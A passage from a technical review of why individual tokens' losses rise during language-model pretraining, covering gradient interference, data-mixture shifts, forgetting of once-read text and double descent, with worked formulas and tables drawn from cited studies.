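This share measures how much of the total change in loss is upward, not how many tokens rise. With M at 0.5, the losses on 100 tokens move by 50 in total, of which 23.75 is upward. Ten tokens could each rise by about 2.4 while ninety fall by about 0.3, or sixty could rise by about 0.4 while forty fall by about 0.66. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 48% of tokens would rise, but the paper's main measurements don't include a count of rising tokens.

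The same numbers can be divided up differently:

| | Before the bend | After the bend |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Falls, averaged over all tokens | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Rises, averaged over all tokens | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Net progress | 0.375 | 0.025 |

Progress shrank by 0.35, of which 0.30 came from smaller falls in loss and only 0.05 from larger rises, so D rose mostly because the falls shrank. That would be expected if most tokens have a single S-shaped drop in loss, as Wang and colleagues propose, and fewer of them are dropping as training goes on. It is accurate to describe interference as the bottleneck, but the numbers fit just as well with a model that is running out of easy improvements.

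"Zero-sum" is also a slight exaggeration. The earlier workshop paper, *Language Model Scaling Laws and Zero-Sum Learning* (Mircea et al., 2024), stated the hypothesis that a model can't lower the loss on one token without raising it on another. At D = 0.95, increases in loss cancel about 90% of the decreases, so the total loss still falls.

### Gradients, model size and optimizers

Interference in the losses should come from opposed gradients, and Mircea and colleagues tested this step separately. Computing a gradient for each token takes about a thousand times more compute than ordinary training, so they used a substitute that needs less, and checked it against the exact per-token gradients on models up to 144 million parameters. The substitute understated the opposition, but its estimates changed in the same way over training. Opposition was already high at the start of training and peaked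 around the bend. After the bend, the changes predicted by the first-order formula correlated with the actual ones at close to 1.

A token's loss can rise even when gradients aren't opposed. Two tokens' gradients can largely agree, and an update along the difference between them will still lower one token's loss and raise the other's. But when the researchers split D into parts, opposition between gradients accounted for most of D.

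Larger models had less interference after the bend, even though their gradients were more opposed on average. The proposed explanation is that a larger model has more weights on which tokens don't conflict, so more directions help many tokens at once. The lower interference accounts for only a small part of larger models' advantage in loss. The 14- and 472-million-parameter models differed by 0.89 in loss at the bend and by 1.08 at the end, so about four fifths of the gap existed before interference peaked. Much of the gap had appeared by step 32.

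Changing the batch size or the length of the training sequences had no visible effect on D, but changing the optimizer did. With AdEMAMix, an alternative to the standard AdamW, interference after the bend was usually lower and the loss fell somewhat faster. With Muon, D rose earlier and later swung up and down as training became unstable. These runs used a different codebase, vocabulary and dataset, so the general pattern doesn't depend on one setup. Mircea and colleagues call the optimizer comparisons preliminary.

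### Groups of examples that pull in opposite directions

D doesn't identify which tokens are in conflict. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) looked for conflicting examples in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* by tracking the loss on every training example and picking out those whose loss had changed most in the last step, in either direction. They worked mainly with image classifiers, where groups of conflicting examples are easy to see. Most pictures with a bright blue background show planes, but some show birds or other things. When an update strengthens the link from "sky" to "plane", the loss falls on planes and rises on the other sky pictures, and the next update reverses this.

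The same method, applied to GPT-2, found similar pairs in text. After a colon, some passages continue with a new line and others with "the". When a sentence ends inside a quotation, some writers put the closing quotation mark before the period and others put it after. The colon alone doesn't determine what comes next, but the model can later learn to use the words before it. For example, a new line is likely after "Here's a list of 5 reasons:" but not after "to me it is obvious:". Until the model can distinguish these cases, any change in its prediction after colons helps one group and hurts the other.

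The swings come from overshooting. Let x be the distance of the model's prediction from the best compromise between two such groups, λ the curvature of the loss there, and η the learning rate. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − η · λ) · x

If η · λ is below 1, x shrinks steadily toward zero. If η · λ is 1.5, a starting value of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, so the model overshoots but settles. If η · λ is 2.2, the same starting value becomes −1.2, then 1.44, and the swings grow. Each time x changes sign, the loss rises on one group and falls on the other.

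Curvature tends to increase during training until η · λ is near 2, a regime known as the edge of stability. In this regime, the loss goes up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over longer ones (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*). Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing groups are a direct cause of this behaviour. The groups are small, so at first the swings in their loss barely affect the average, but eventually the swings grow large enough to make it spike.

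Their evidence has limits, which they mostly acknowledge. They sorted the examples into groups by eye, gave no formal definition of an opposing signal, and used the whole training set for every update in most experiments. In an image classifier trained on ordinary batches of 128, the paired groups still swung in opposite patterns, but not at every step and not always in opposite directions.

### Short swings and lasting rises

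In those image models, the loss rose on about half of all training examples at any given step. This count includes every brief fluctuation, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how common rising tokens are.

Swings depend on the learning rate. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained an image classifier with a very small learning rate, the swings disappeared, but the network relied increasingly on features such as sky colour. They suggest that swings can be useful, because the group hurt by an overused feature has the larger gradient, which pushes the network to use that feature less. Chen and colleagues report a similar effect in language models of 22 and 130 million parameters, where raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still lead to a lower validation loss at the end.

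Swings also matter less over long intervals. Suppose every token's loss falls steadily by 0.01 per thousand steps and also swings by 0.2 between any two checkpoints, up for half the tokens and down for the other half. Between checkpoints a thousand steps apart, half the losses rise by 0.19 and half fall by 0.21, so D = 0.95. Between checkpoints 30,000 steps apart, the steady fall adds up to 0.3, which is larger than the swing, so every token's loss falls and D = 0. D can therefore be 0.95 over a short interval even when no token's loss rises over a longer one.

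Mircea and colleagues saw this kind of effect in an early experiment, where D dropped abruptly each time the gap between checkpoints became ten times longer, then climbed again. With a constant gap of 1,000 steps, D approached its maximum sooner than with gaps that doubled. They therefore used doubling gaps for their main results, which they say understate the interference. As a measure of lasting rises, though, the main results are more likely to overstate the interference. Late in training, the average loss falls so slowly that even a gap of 100,000 steps adds little lasting change, and each token's loss at both checkpoints still depends on where it is in its swing.

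The learning rate in these runs stayed constant after the first 2,000 steps, which probably made this worse. In further runs it declined gradually, as is usual in practice, and the final loss fell from 2.80 to 2.69 for the largest model but by only 0.02 for the smallest. Smaller swings may partly explain the improvement, but the paper gives only the loss curves of these runs and not their D.

Averaging each token's loss over several neighbouring checkpoints before taking differences would remove most of the swings, as would lowering the learning rate before each measurement. The main checkpoints can't be averaged this way because they are at powers of two. Rises that recur at the same point in runs with shuffled data, as in the two tokens that Chang and colleagues plot, are unlikely to be swings. The drop below chance that Dahiya and Blondin found is also unlikely to be one, because it developed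 and reversed over several thousand steps.

Overshooting might still explain some of the interference in language models. Mircea and colleagues reject this explanation because the curvature of the loss along the update peaked before the bend and then fell. But Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kalra and colleagues in which curvature kept growing in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both findings can be right if Kalra and colleagues measured curvature along the steepest direction in the space of weights, since an update may lie mostly along flatter directions.

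### Whether interference causes the rises

For small updates, the first-order formula makes it true by definition that a token's loss rises because an update moved the parameters uphill on that token's loss. This holds whether context is overriding a bigram prediction, one strategy is displacing another, or the last batch was unusual. Interference is therefore compatible with all of these explanations and describes what they have in common in a single step.

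High interference doesn't mean that training is going badly, either. Suppose 70% of colons precede a new line and 30% precede "the", and the model can't tell the cases apart. Let p be the probability it gives to the new line, and let training adjust only log(p / (1 − p)). The loss gradient is then −(1 − p) for each new line and p for each "the".

| p | Pull from 700 new lines | Pull from 300 cases of "the" | Interference between gradients |
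|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −350 | +150 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | −280 | +180 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | −210 | +210 | 1.00 |

Interference is complete exactly when the predicted probabilities are correct. At that point, any small change in p raises the loss on one group by as much as it lowers it on the other. Many contexts in real text have more than one possible continuation, so a model whose probabilities are close to correct, given what it can distinguish, will have D near 1. The model can then improve further only by finding something in the context that separates the groups, which lets both losses fall.

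*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) supports the idea that opposition depends on what a model can already represent. When language models pretrained on text began training on time series (successive measurements of one quantity), the gradients of different series were aligned from the first step and the loss fell immediately. In randomly initialized models, alignment stayed near zero until step 64 to 256, when the loss also began to fall. But near-zero alignment means that the gradients were unrelated rather than opposed, unlike the near-complete cancellation that Mircea and colleagues found after the bend.

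To show that training on one group of examples raises the loss on another, you have to change the data and train again. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. It learned first to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow during the first stage, when the two needed the same answer, and raised it during the second, when they needed different ones. Retraining without the dog confirmed that its effect on the other items changed in this way.

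They also removed individual items for only short periods of training. Losses on the other items changed most when the removal covered the stage when the removed item's estimated influence was greatest. This is causal evidence that a training example can help another at one stage and harm it at the next. Lee and colleagues found that the estimated influence of tokens on one another in language models also changed at known stages of learning. Those results are estimates, however, and the retraining tests used the small network.

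A similar experiment on text could leave out passages where a new line follows a colon. One would train without them for a few thousand steps, at the point when the loss on "the" after colons usually rises, and check whether that loss still rises.

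## Changes in the training data

A developer can also change the data mixture while a model trains. If the new mixture contains less of some kind of text, the model will give that text less probability, and the loss on its tokens will rise. Loss can also rise on a passage when the mixture stays the same, because the model predicts the passage better just after training on it and later updates undo part of the gain. This second effect only occurs on text the model has trained on, whereas a change in the mixture can also raise the loss on held-out tokens.

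### How a smaller share changes the best prediction

Developers often change the data mixture near the end of training by adding high-quality text, recent text, mathematics, code or instructions (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2026, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*). The 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 trained on a special blend for the last 5.7% of its run.

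Suppose mathematics makes up 20% of the training text, and its share then falls to 5%. In mathematical text, "x" follows "Let" half the time, and in other text 1% of the time. The best prediction for "x" is

p = w · 0.5 + (1 − w) · 0.01

where w is the probability that the passage is mathematical, given everything before "x". It depends on the share of mathematics in the data and on how strongly the preceding text suggests mathematics.

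| Text before "x" | w at 20% | w at 5% | Loss at 20% | Loss at 5% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common in mathematics and elsewhere | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.21 bits | 4.86 bits | 1.65 bits |
| 10 times as common in mathematics | 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.47 bits | 2.48 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 100 times as common in mathematics | 0.96 | 0.84 | 1.06 bits | 1.25 bits | 0.19 bits |

The loss rises most where the text gives few clues to its subject, but it falls on tokens that are typical of other text. If "him" follows "Let" in 10% of other text and never in mathematics, the loss on "him" in the first row's context falls by 0.25 bits. The model is correctly calibrated to the new mixture whether the loss rises or falls.

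The odds that a passage is mathematical fall from 1:4 to 1:19, a factor of 4.75. If a model adjusts correctly, its loss on any token can therefore rise by at most log₂ 4.75 = 2.25 bits, which is less than the 2.5 bits that Chang and colleagues count as a sudden jump. A larger rise requires a larger shift in the data or a model that overcorrects.

If the new data contain no mathematics at all, the limit no longer applies. The data also contain no evidence about what follows a passage that occurs only in mathematics, and so no evidence for changing the model's prediction there. If the loss there rises, the rise is a side effect of training on other text, and "lost ability" is a fair description.

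### Continued training on one subject

The 12% figure comes from a run with an extreme change in training data. TinyLlama had trained mostly on general web text and code, and then trained only on mathematical web pages. Which tokens should rise in loss depends on the validation text. In ordinary prose, they would be tokens that the model learned from mathematical pages to treat as unlikely, while in mathematical pages they would be tokens that are normal in prose but rare in mathematics, like "him" after "Let".

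Lin and colleagues also selected training data token by token. Their model reads whole passages, but only some of the tokens count towards the loss (60% for TinyLlama). These are the tokens that the model predicts much worse than a reference model trained on high-quality mathematical text does. The loss on the other tokens rose significantly, even though the model still read them as context.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, measured how much continued training raises the loss on the old kinds of text. They continued training released models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, usually on 40 million tokens of Korean, code or mathematics, without mixing in any of the original data. They measured the average loss on held-out text from the other domains. They expected a larger rise when the new data lacked the old text's vocabulary, so they also calculated what share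 of the tokens in the old text occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the new data.

| New data | Rare share, Pythia | Rise, Pythia 410M | Rise, Pythia 1.4B | Rare share, Qwen2.5 | Rise, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 nats | 0.056 nats | 50.6% | 0.026 nats |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 nats | 0.083 nats | 52.5% | 0.181 nats |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 nats | 0.512 nats | 61.3% | 0.626 nats |

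The order is as expected in all three models, but the Korean runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 and the others used 0.00003 or less. When Han and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Korean at 0.00003, the loss rose by only 0.137 nats, less than the 0.181 nats for code at the same rate. The samples of old text differed slightly, but much of the gap between Korean and the other data evidently comes from the learning rate. The comparison of mathematics with code in the Pythia models is fairer because both used the same rate.

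Their experiments on the cause are more convincing. A language model has a vector for each vocabulary item, called its output embedding, and scores the item by comparing this vector with a vector h that represents the context. The gradient for item t is

(pₜ − 1) · h if t comes next, and pₜ · h if it does not

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to t. If an item never comes next in the Korean data, every update lowers its score. The gradients are tiny, but the Adam optimizer divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Tiny gradients that always point the same way therefore produce full-sized steps.

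Han and colleagues froze the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients while the models trained on Korean. This removed 31% to 51% of the rise in loss in five models, which still learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. Freezing as many weights elsewhere in the network removed at most 12% in those models. They also added a larger constant to Adam's divisor for the output embeddings, which shrinks the steps that come from tiny gradients. That removed 39% to 68% of the rise in seven of the eight models they tried. In the smallest model, the larger constant worked only at lower learning rates. Trying to reverse the drift after training undid less than 5% of the rise.

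These are averages over whole domains, but the mechanism suggests that much of the rise is on words that the new text lacks. But when the new data were English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the rise in the Pythia models, while freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 40% but somewhat impaired learning. A shift to a new subject in the same language could therefore raise losses for other reasons.

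Benchmark scores also fell, so the rise in loss was more than a recalibration. After training on mathematics with 1% of the original data mixed in, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 3.2 points lower on a set of five benchmark tasks. With the larger constant in Adam's divisor, it scored only 0.5 points lower.

*EvoLM* (2025), a study of small models trained in several stages, found that the models got worse at general tasks the longer they continued training on one domain. It proposes mixing in a little of the original data as a remedy. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared general Qwen2.5 models with versions specialised in code or mathematics and found low to moderate forgetting, with more in the mathematical models and less in larger models. A benchmark score can stay the same while many per-token losses rise, so these results probably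 understate how many tokens are affected.

### Text that a model reads only once

Researchers have studied how models forget single passages mostly because of privacy, since a model that remembers a passage might reveal it.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters on WikiText-103, a corpus of about 103 million tokens. They interrupted training for one pass over the whole validation set, then resumed normal training. They counted a token as memorised if the model predicted it as the most probable next token. After normal training resumed, the memorised share of the validation set fell quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a floor that was higher in larger models. In the 125-million-parameter model, the floor was nearly the same whether the interruption came at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass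 through the corpus.

Part of that floor doesn't come from memorisation. A model that had never trained on the validation set would still predict many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would predict more. Better prediction in general could therefore partly explain the higher floor in larger models. Perplexity on the validation set kept rising after the memorised share had levelled off, so the model generally gave the correct tokens lower probability without changing many of its top predictions. Some of this increase may have come from training on the same small corpus dozens of times, which can raise the loss on unseen text by itself.

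Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, avoided the first problem by using sequences of random tokens, which no model can predict without having trained on them. They inserted a batch of 4,096 into the training of a 110-million-parameter model, repeating each sequence between 1 and 100 times. They then ranked each sequence by its loss among many possible random sequences and calculated its "exposure":

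exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank)

An exposure of 1 means that the sequence ranks in the middle, as it would by chance. The inserted sequences reached about 2, which puts them in the top quarter, and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. Sequences with more repetitions started with higher exposure, and it fell more slowly. A speech recognition model forgot less completely. Its exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps and to about 2 after another 40,000.

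Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They looked for hard-to-compress passages that the 1-billion-parameter Pythia and 7-billion-parameter Amber models had read once, early in training. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens. For most passages, the continuation was far from the original at every checkpoint. The model could reproduce a small group of passages nearly word for word, but this ability came and went with no overall trend. Some passages that the model could not reproduce at step 10,000 came back within the next 10,000 steps, though the model had not read them again.

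Duan and colleagues then added a little random noise to the weights of the step-10,000 model, 200 times for each passage, and kept the best result. This recovered "latent" passages, which would come back later in training, but not passages that the model never memorised or had not yet read. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model didn't recover the latent passages. The loss on these passages was also much lower than on the others. A token's loss can stay low even when the model fails to reproduce the passage, because the model always picks the most probable token and a single wrong choice can make the rest of the continuation wrong.

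The two studies are compatible, because Jagielski and colleagues measured how memorization of a batch of random sequences fades, while Duan and colleagues chose the few natural passages that persisted. The model also probably read some of those passages, or close variants of them, more than once. Duan and colleagues' printed examples include an automatic message in Spanish from an Ubuntu chat channel and a disclaimer from a product-review site, and many other pages contain similar wording. Their filter removes passages that share a run of 30 tokens with other training text, but it would miss slightly different versions. Training on these near-copies could then have reinforced the model's memory of the passages.

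### The final model's loss on its own training data

Bergsma and colleagues measured the fading across a whole run. After training ends, they calculate the final model's loss on every training batch, in the order in which the model read them:

Lᵣₑ(t) = loss of the final model on the batch from step t

The model's loss on early batches is close to its loss on text it was never trained on, and this re-evaluation curve dips for batches from some later point in training. If the model had retained all its data equally well, the curve would be flat, because every batch came from the same mixture.

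The position of the dip depends on the learning rate. Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and cut the learning rate to a hundredth after 70% of training. The loss on new batches fell quickly after the cut, as it usually does, but the re-evaluation curve was lowest for batches from just before the cut and rose for later ones. The model therefore retained less of the most recent text than of the text it read shortly before the cut.

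The reason lies in AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The final weights are a weighted average of all the updates, in which the update at step i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ · ∏ (1 − ηⱼλ), multiplied over all later steps j

where η is the learning rate and λ sets how fast the weights shrink. Suppose ηλ is 0.001 for 7,000 steps and then 0.00001 for 3,000. The last update before the cut counts about 97 times as much as the final update, and an update from 3,000 steps before the cut still counts about five times as much. Early updates lose further value because the rest of the model has changed since, so Bergsma and colleagues multiply a power of cᵢ by a power of the fraction of training completed. The predicted curves correlated at about 0.98 with the measured ones, in models of up to 3.3 billion parameters.

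Jagielski and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier whose learning rate dropped to a tenth of its value partway through training. The model forgot images it trained on just before the drop more slowly than images it trained on just after.

The order of the data also affects the loss on whole domains. Bergsma and colleagues trained ten copies of the 610-million-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of a code-heavy blend in a different tenth of each run. The loss on held-out text from that blend was lowest when the blend came where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. A domain's loss can therefore end higher because the model trained on it at an unfavourable time. Training on a domain very late can also have little effect. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained on mathematics problems for about three steps at a learning rate close to zero,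 and its scores on such problems did not improve.

The dip was smaller in models that trained on more tokens per parameter, so fading probably matters less in models trained on very large corpora. Re-evaluation curves also measure each batch only once, at the end of training, so they don't show how a token's loss changes over time. Typically, the loss on a passage would drop when the model trains on it, then climb back to where it would have been without that training. That level is usually lower than the loss before the drop because the model has improved in general.

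### Rises that occur while the data stay the same

Chang and colleagues shuffled their data, so a shift in the mixture can't explain the rises they found. If 20% of the sequences in their corpus were mathematical, the share in a batch of 256 would vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. The average share over 1,000 steps would vary by only 0.08 points, so the share would never fall to 5% for long. Fading can't explain the rises either, because the tokens were held out of training.

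Data changes are a much better explanation for the rises that Lin and colleagues counted, though some of those rises must come from noise and from the conflicts between tokens that occur in any training run. Data changes could also explain late rises in models with a special final training phase, such as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The new data are the likely cause if a token's loss starts to rise when the data mix changes, but something else started the rise if it began earlier.

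## Tokens whose loss rises and then falls a second time

When a token's loss rises and then falls again, the context probably did support the token, and something made the prediction worse for a while. A permanent rise may only mean that the model had earlier given the token too much probability. Xia and colleagues saw the second fall on the same tokens in OPT models of several sizes and called the pattern double descent. Other researchers had coined that term for the average error on a whole test set, where the standard explanation is that the model first fits noise in its training data and later generalises.

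### Double descent over model size and over training time

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers of increasing size for up to 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. As the models grew, their error on new data fell, rose, and then fell again. Statistics textbooks predict only the first fall and the rise, because a larger model captures real patterns that a small one misses, but beyond some size it also fits accidents of its training sample.

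The same shape appeared over training time. A large classifier's test error fell, rose and fell again within one run. A medium-sized classifier's error fell and then rose, and a small one's kept falling.

The peak came where a model could barely fit its training data. At that point, roughly one setting of the weights fits every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and fitting them all distorts the model's other predictions. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the mislabelled examples without distorting other predictions much. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post by a co-author of the paper, illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point but stays close to the true curve.

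Linear models show the peak exactly. Suppose a model fits p weights to n training examples whose inputs are independent draws from a bell curve, and chooses the smallest weights when several settings fit perfectly. Noise of variance σ² in the training labels then adds this much to the expected test error:

σ² · p / (n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1

σ² · n / (p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1

With 100 training examples, the added error is:

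| Number of weights | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, in multiples of σ² | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

The noise adds as little error to a model with 1,000 weights as to one with 10. The table leaves out the error from missing the true pattern, which also depends on the number of weights. The effect is therefore not limited to neural networks, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates its discovery to about three decades before the recent interest in it.

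To cover model size and training time together, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

"Deep Double Descent" defines a training procedure's effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of training examples it can fit with an average training error of at most ε, and uses ε = 0.1. Larger models and longer training raise the EMC. The paper's hypothesis is that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, but may increase test error when the two are close. Extra data can then do harm, because a model that was comfortably large enough for the smaller dataset may be barely large enough for the bigger one. In the paper's translation experiments, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training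 sentences than with 4,000.

Those translation models are their only experiments on text, and they support only half of the analogy with Xia and colleagues' tokens. The transformers' per-token perplexity peaked as model size increased, but not over training time. Peaks over training time appeared only in settings where the researchers had deliberately mislabeled some training images.

Ordinary text arguably contains label noise, because a passage that could continue in several ways appears with only one continuation. This noise might be enough to produce a peak over training time in a language model, but the translation data had the same kind of ambiguity and produced no such peak.

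### The same tokens in models of different sizes

Xia and colleagues chose tokens whose perplexity trended upward in one OPT model, then plotted those tokens' average perplexity in the others.

| Model used to choose the tokens | Average perplexity of the same tokens in other models |
|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, from the 10% mark | In larger models, it rises and then falls |
| 6.7 billion, from the 10% mark | In larger models, it rises, and it falls again only at 175 billion |
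| 6.7 billion, from the 40% mark | Much the same, but the changes are far milder |
| 175 billion, from the 10% or 20% mark (the paper gives both) | In smaller models, it falls, turning up only at the end of training for 13 and 30 billion |

A token's loss can rise and stay high in a small model but fall again in a larger one, and a token whose loss rises in the largest model may not have started rising in a small one. This would happen if every model went through the same sequence of changes and larger models got further through it.

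To test this, Xia and colleagues replotted the curves against validation perplexity, their measure of the model's overall progress, instead of training compute. The curves of different models then largely overlapped. For most tokens, a small model late in training and a large model early in training make similar predictions if their average loss is the same.

The exception is the group of tokens whose loss rose in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the 10% mark. The larger models' loss curves for these tokens overlapped, rising and then falling, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model's loss kept rising. So the smaller model did not behave here like a larger model that had stopped early.

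Much of this exception could be a selection effect, because the loss on some of the chosen tokens probably rose only through noise or a quirk of this model's training run. Xia and colleagues report something similar for tokens chosen on the 6.7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter models. In each case, all the curves follow a similar trend except the curve of the model used to choose the tokens. The 175-billion-parameter model can't be checked this way, because no other model reaches its lowest validation perplexities.

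A group's average loss can also rise and then fall when no single token's loss does both. Suppose the loss on half the tokens in a group rises by 2 bits early and stays there, while the loss on the other half falls by 2 bits later. The group's average rises by 1 bit and then returns to where it began. In the larger models, the loss on some of the chosen tokens could therefore have risen permanently while the loss on others fell late.

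The 269 relearned tokens that Chang and colleagues reported are the better evidence that the loss on a single token can rise and then fall again. Their models had only 124 million parameters, so a recovery doesn't require a large model. In 2026, Wang and colleagues released the loss histories of a million single tokens. These could be used to count recoveries in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

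### Overfitting first, or an intermediate rule

Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models "first overfit to this subset of tokens" and later generalise better on them. They list the lack of a concrete explanation as a limitation, and say they don't know whether the effect comes from the data, the training objective or the optimizer.

A token's loss may also rise and fall again without overfitting, if the model drops a crude rule that happened to suit the token before it learns a better rule that predicts it properly. Training can favour dropping the crude rule if its immediate replacement is more accurate on most other tokens. For example, the loss on "was" after "The cousin she had often spoken of" rises at the bigram stage, when the model predicts from the previous word alone, and falls once the model uses the whole sentence.

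On model size, the two explanations predict the same thing. If overfitting is the cause, a medium-sized model gets stuck at the peak and a larger one gets past it, as Nakkiran and colleagues found with images. If an intermediate rule is the cause, the small model never learns the better rule. The comparison of OPT models therefore can't decide between them, but other measurements could:

| Measurement | Overfitting, then generalising | A crude rule dropped too early |
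|---|---|---|
| Loss on similar tokens in text the model has already trained on | Keeps falling while the held-out loss rises | Rises along with the held-out loss |
| A run in which the model reads every passage only once | Little or no rise | The same rise |
| Runs on two different samples of the same kind of text | Mostly different tokens rise | Mostly the same tokens rise |
| Average of several such runs' predictions at the peak | Much lower loss than a single run | Little better than a single run |
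| Predictions at the first low point | No particular pattern | Close to word frequency, an n-gram or another simple rule |

The row about averaging is based on an experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which combining several models helped considerably near the peak. If the errors there come from how each model happened to fit noise, averaging partly cancels them, but it does not cancel errors that come from a rule the models share.

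The overlap of the curves when plotted against validation perplexity is some evidence against overfitting. OPT models of all sizes trained on the same data, so the model with 175 billion parameters had about 135 times as many parameters per training token as the one with 1.3 billion. If memorisation caused the rise in loss, the size and timing of the rise should depend heavily on this ratio. The overlap would be explained more simply if every model learned a sequence of rules in the same order. But validation perplexity could also be a proxy for effective complexity, since perplexity falls and effective complexity rises with both model size and training time.

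The five runs of Chang and colleagues can't settle the row about different samples, because they shared a corpus.

Two cases at the start of training support the explanation that models pass through an intermediate rule. In the first, loss on the artificial bigram text of Belrose and colleagues rose and fell a second time when the Pythia models had read only a tiny part of their corpus. In the second, Dahiya and Blondin found a dip below chance. The average loss on ordinary text kept falling across the dip, both in the released Pythia model and in one they trained separately, so the models were not overfitting in general. But this dip came from acquiring a crude rule, copying the repeated name, rather than from dropping one.

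Neither case covers the tokens that Xia and colleagues studied, whose loss rose after at least a tenth of training. Nobody has published any of the table's measurements for those tokens.

### Does the name fit?

The curves have the right shape, but the standard explanation also requires a model to fit its training data almost perfectly, and the OPT models did not. Xia and colleagues describe changes in benchmark scores as validation perplexity falls below 8, which is a loss of 2.08 nats. In their translation experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues also measured training error as minus the log-probability of the correct token, and their threshold for a near-perfect fit was 0.1, about a twentieth of the OPT loss. The training loss of the OPT models must have been somewhat lower than their validation loss, because they read some of their text more than once, but not by a factor of 20.

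A narrower version of the claim could still be true. A model could fit one small part of its corpus almost perfectly while its loss on the rest stays high, and its loss on held-out text that resembles that part could rise and then fall. The model would have to see that part many times for this to happen.

"Double descent" also suggests that the whole model gets worse for a while, as the image classifiers did. In the OPT models, validation perplexity fell gradually throughout training, and only the perplexity of chosen tokens rose. "Rise and recovery" would describe those tokens without implying a cause.

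### What happens when models reread their data

A language model's average test loss shows double descent if enough of its training text is repeated. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique data, with a small part repeated many times. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of all training tokens, an 800-million-parameter model did only as well as a normally trained model half its size. When 90% of the training tokens were repeats, the test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, it had a plateau instead of a rise.

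Memorising repeated tokens can lower the average training loss even if it raises the loss on held-out text. Suppose a tenth of the training tokens are repeats and the loss on every token is 3 bits. Memorising the repeats completely would lower the average training loss by 0.3 bits. The average would still fall if the loss on the other nine tenths rose by less than 0.33 bits. Held-out text resembles those other tokens, so its loss would rise too.

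Hernandez and colleagues also found that the damage was worst when the number of repeats was in a middle range. They suspect that the repeated text in this range is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to take up much of its capacity. One conjecture is that the second fall comes after the model has memorised this text, because tokens with almost no loss have almost no gradient, so the updates can then improve predictions of other tokens.

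Training on repeated data especially harmed copying, including the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a token-by-token comparison, the model trained on repeated data did worse on names that had already appeared in the passage. If overfitting explains the rising losses in the OPT models, many of the rising tokens should be second mentions. Xia and colleagues don't report checking for this.

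Repeating the whole corpus a few times does much less harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. Models trained for 44 epochs did badly, and their loss rose partway through training. With 100 million unique tokens, the loss was higher at 200 epochs and then fell again with more epochs, which is double descent over training time.

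That last result compares the final losses of separate runs with different numbers of epochs, so it doesn't show a single model's loss rising and then falling again. It also comes from a very small corpus, for which the best single-epoch model would have only about 7 million parameters.

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how many fresh tokens the repeated ones are worth:

D′ = U + 15.4 · U · (1 − e^(−R / 15.4))

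U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first. The formula can be applied to the models in which researchers have observed rising tokens:

| Training run | Unique tokens | Tokens read | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT models | 180 billion | 300 billion | 297 billion |
| Models of Chang and colleagues | 5.1 billion | 33 billion | 28 billion |
| 200 passes over a small corpus | 0.1 billion | 20 billion | 1.6 billion |

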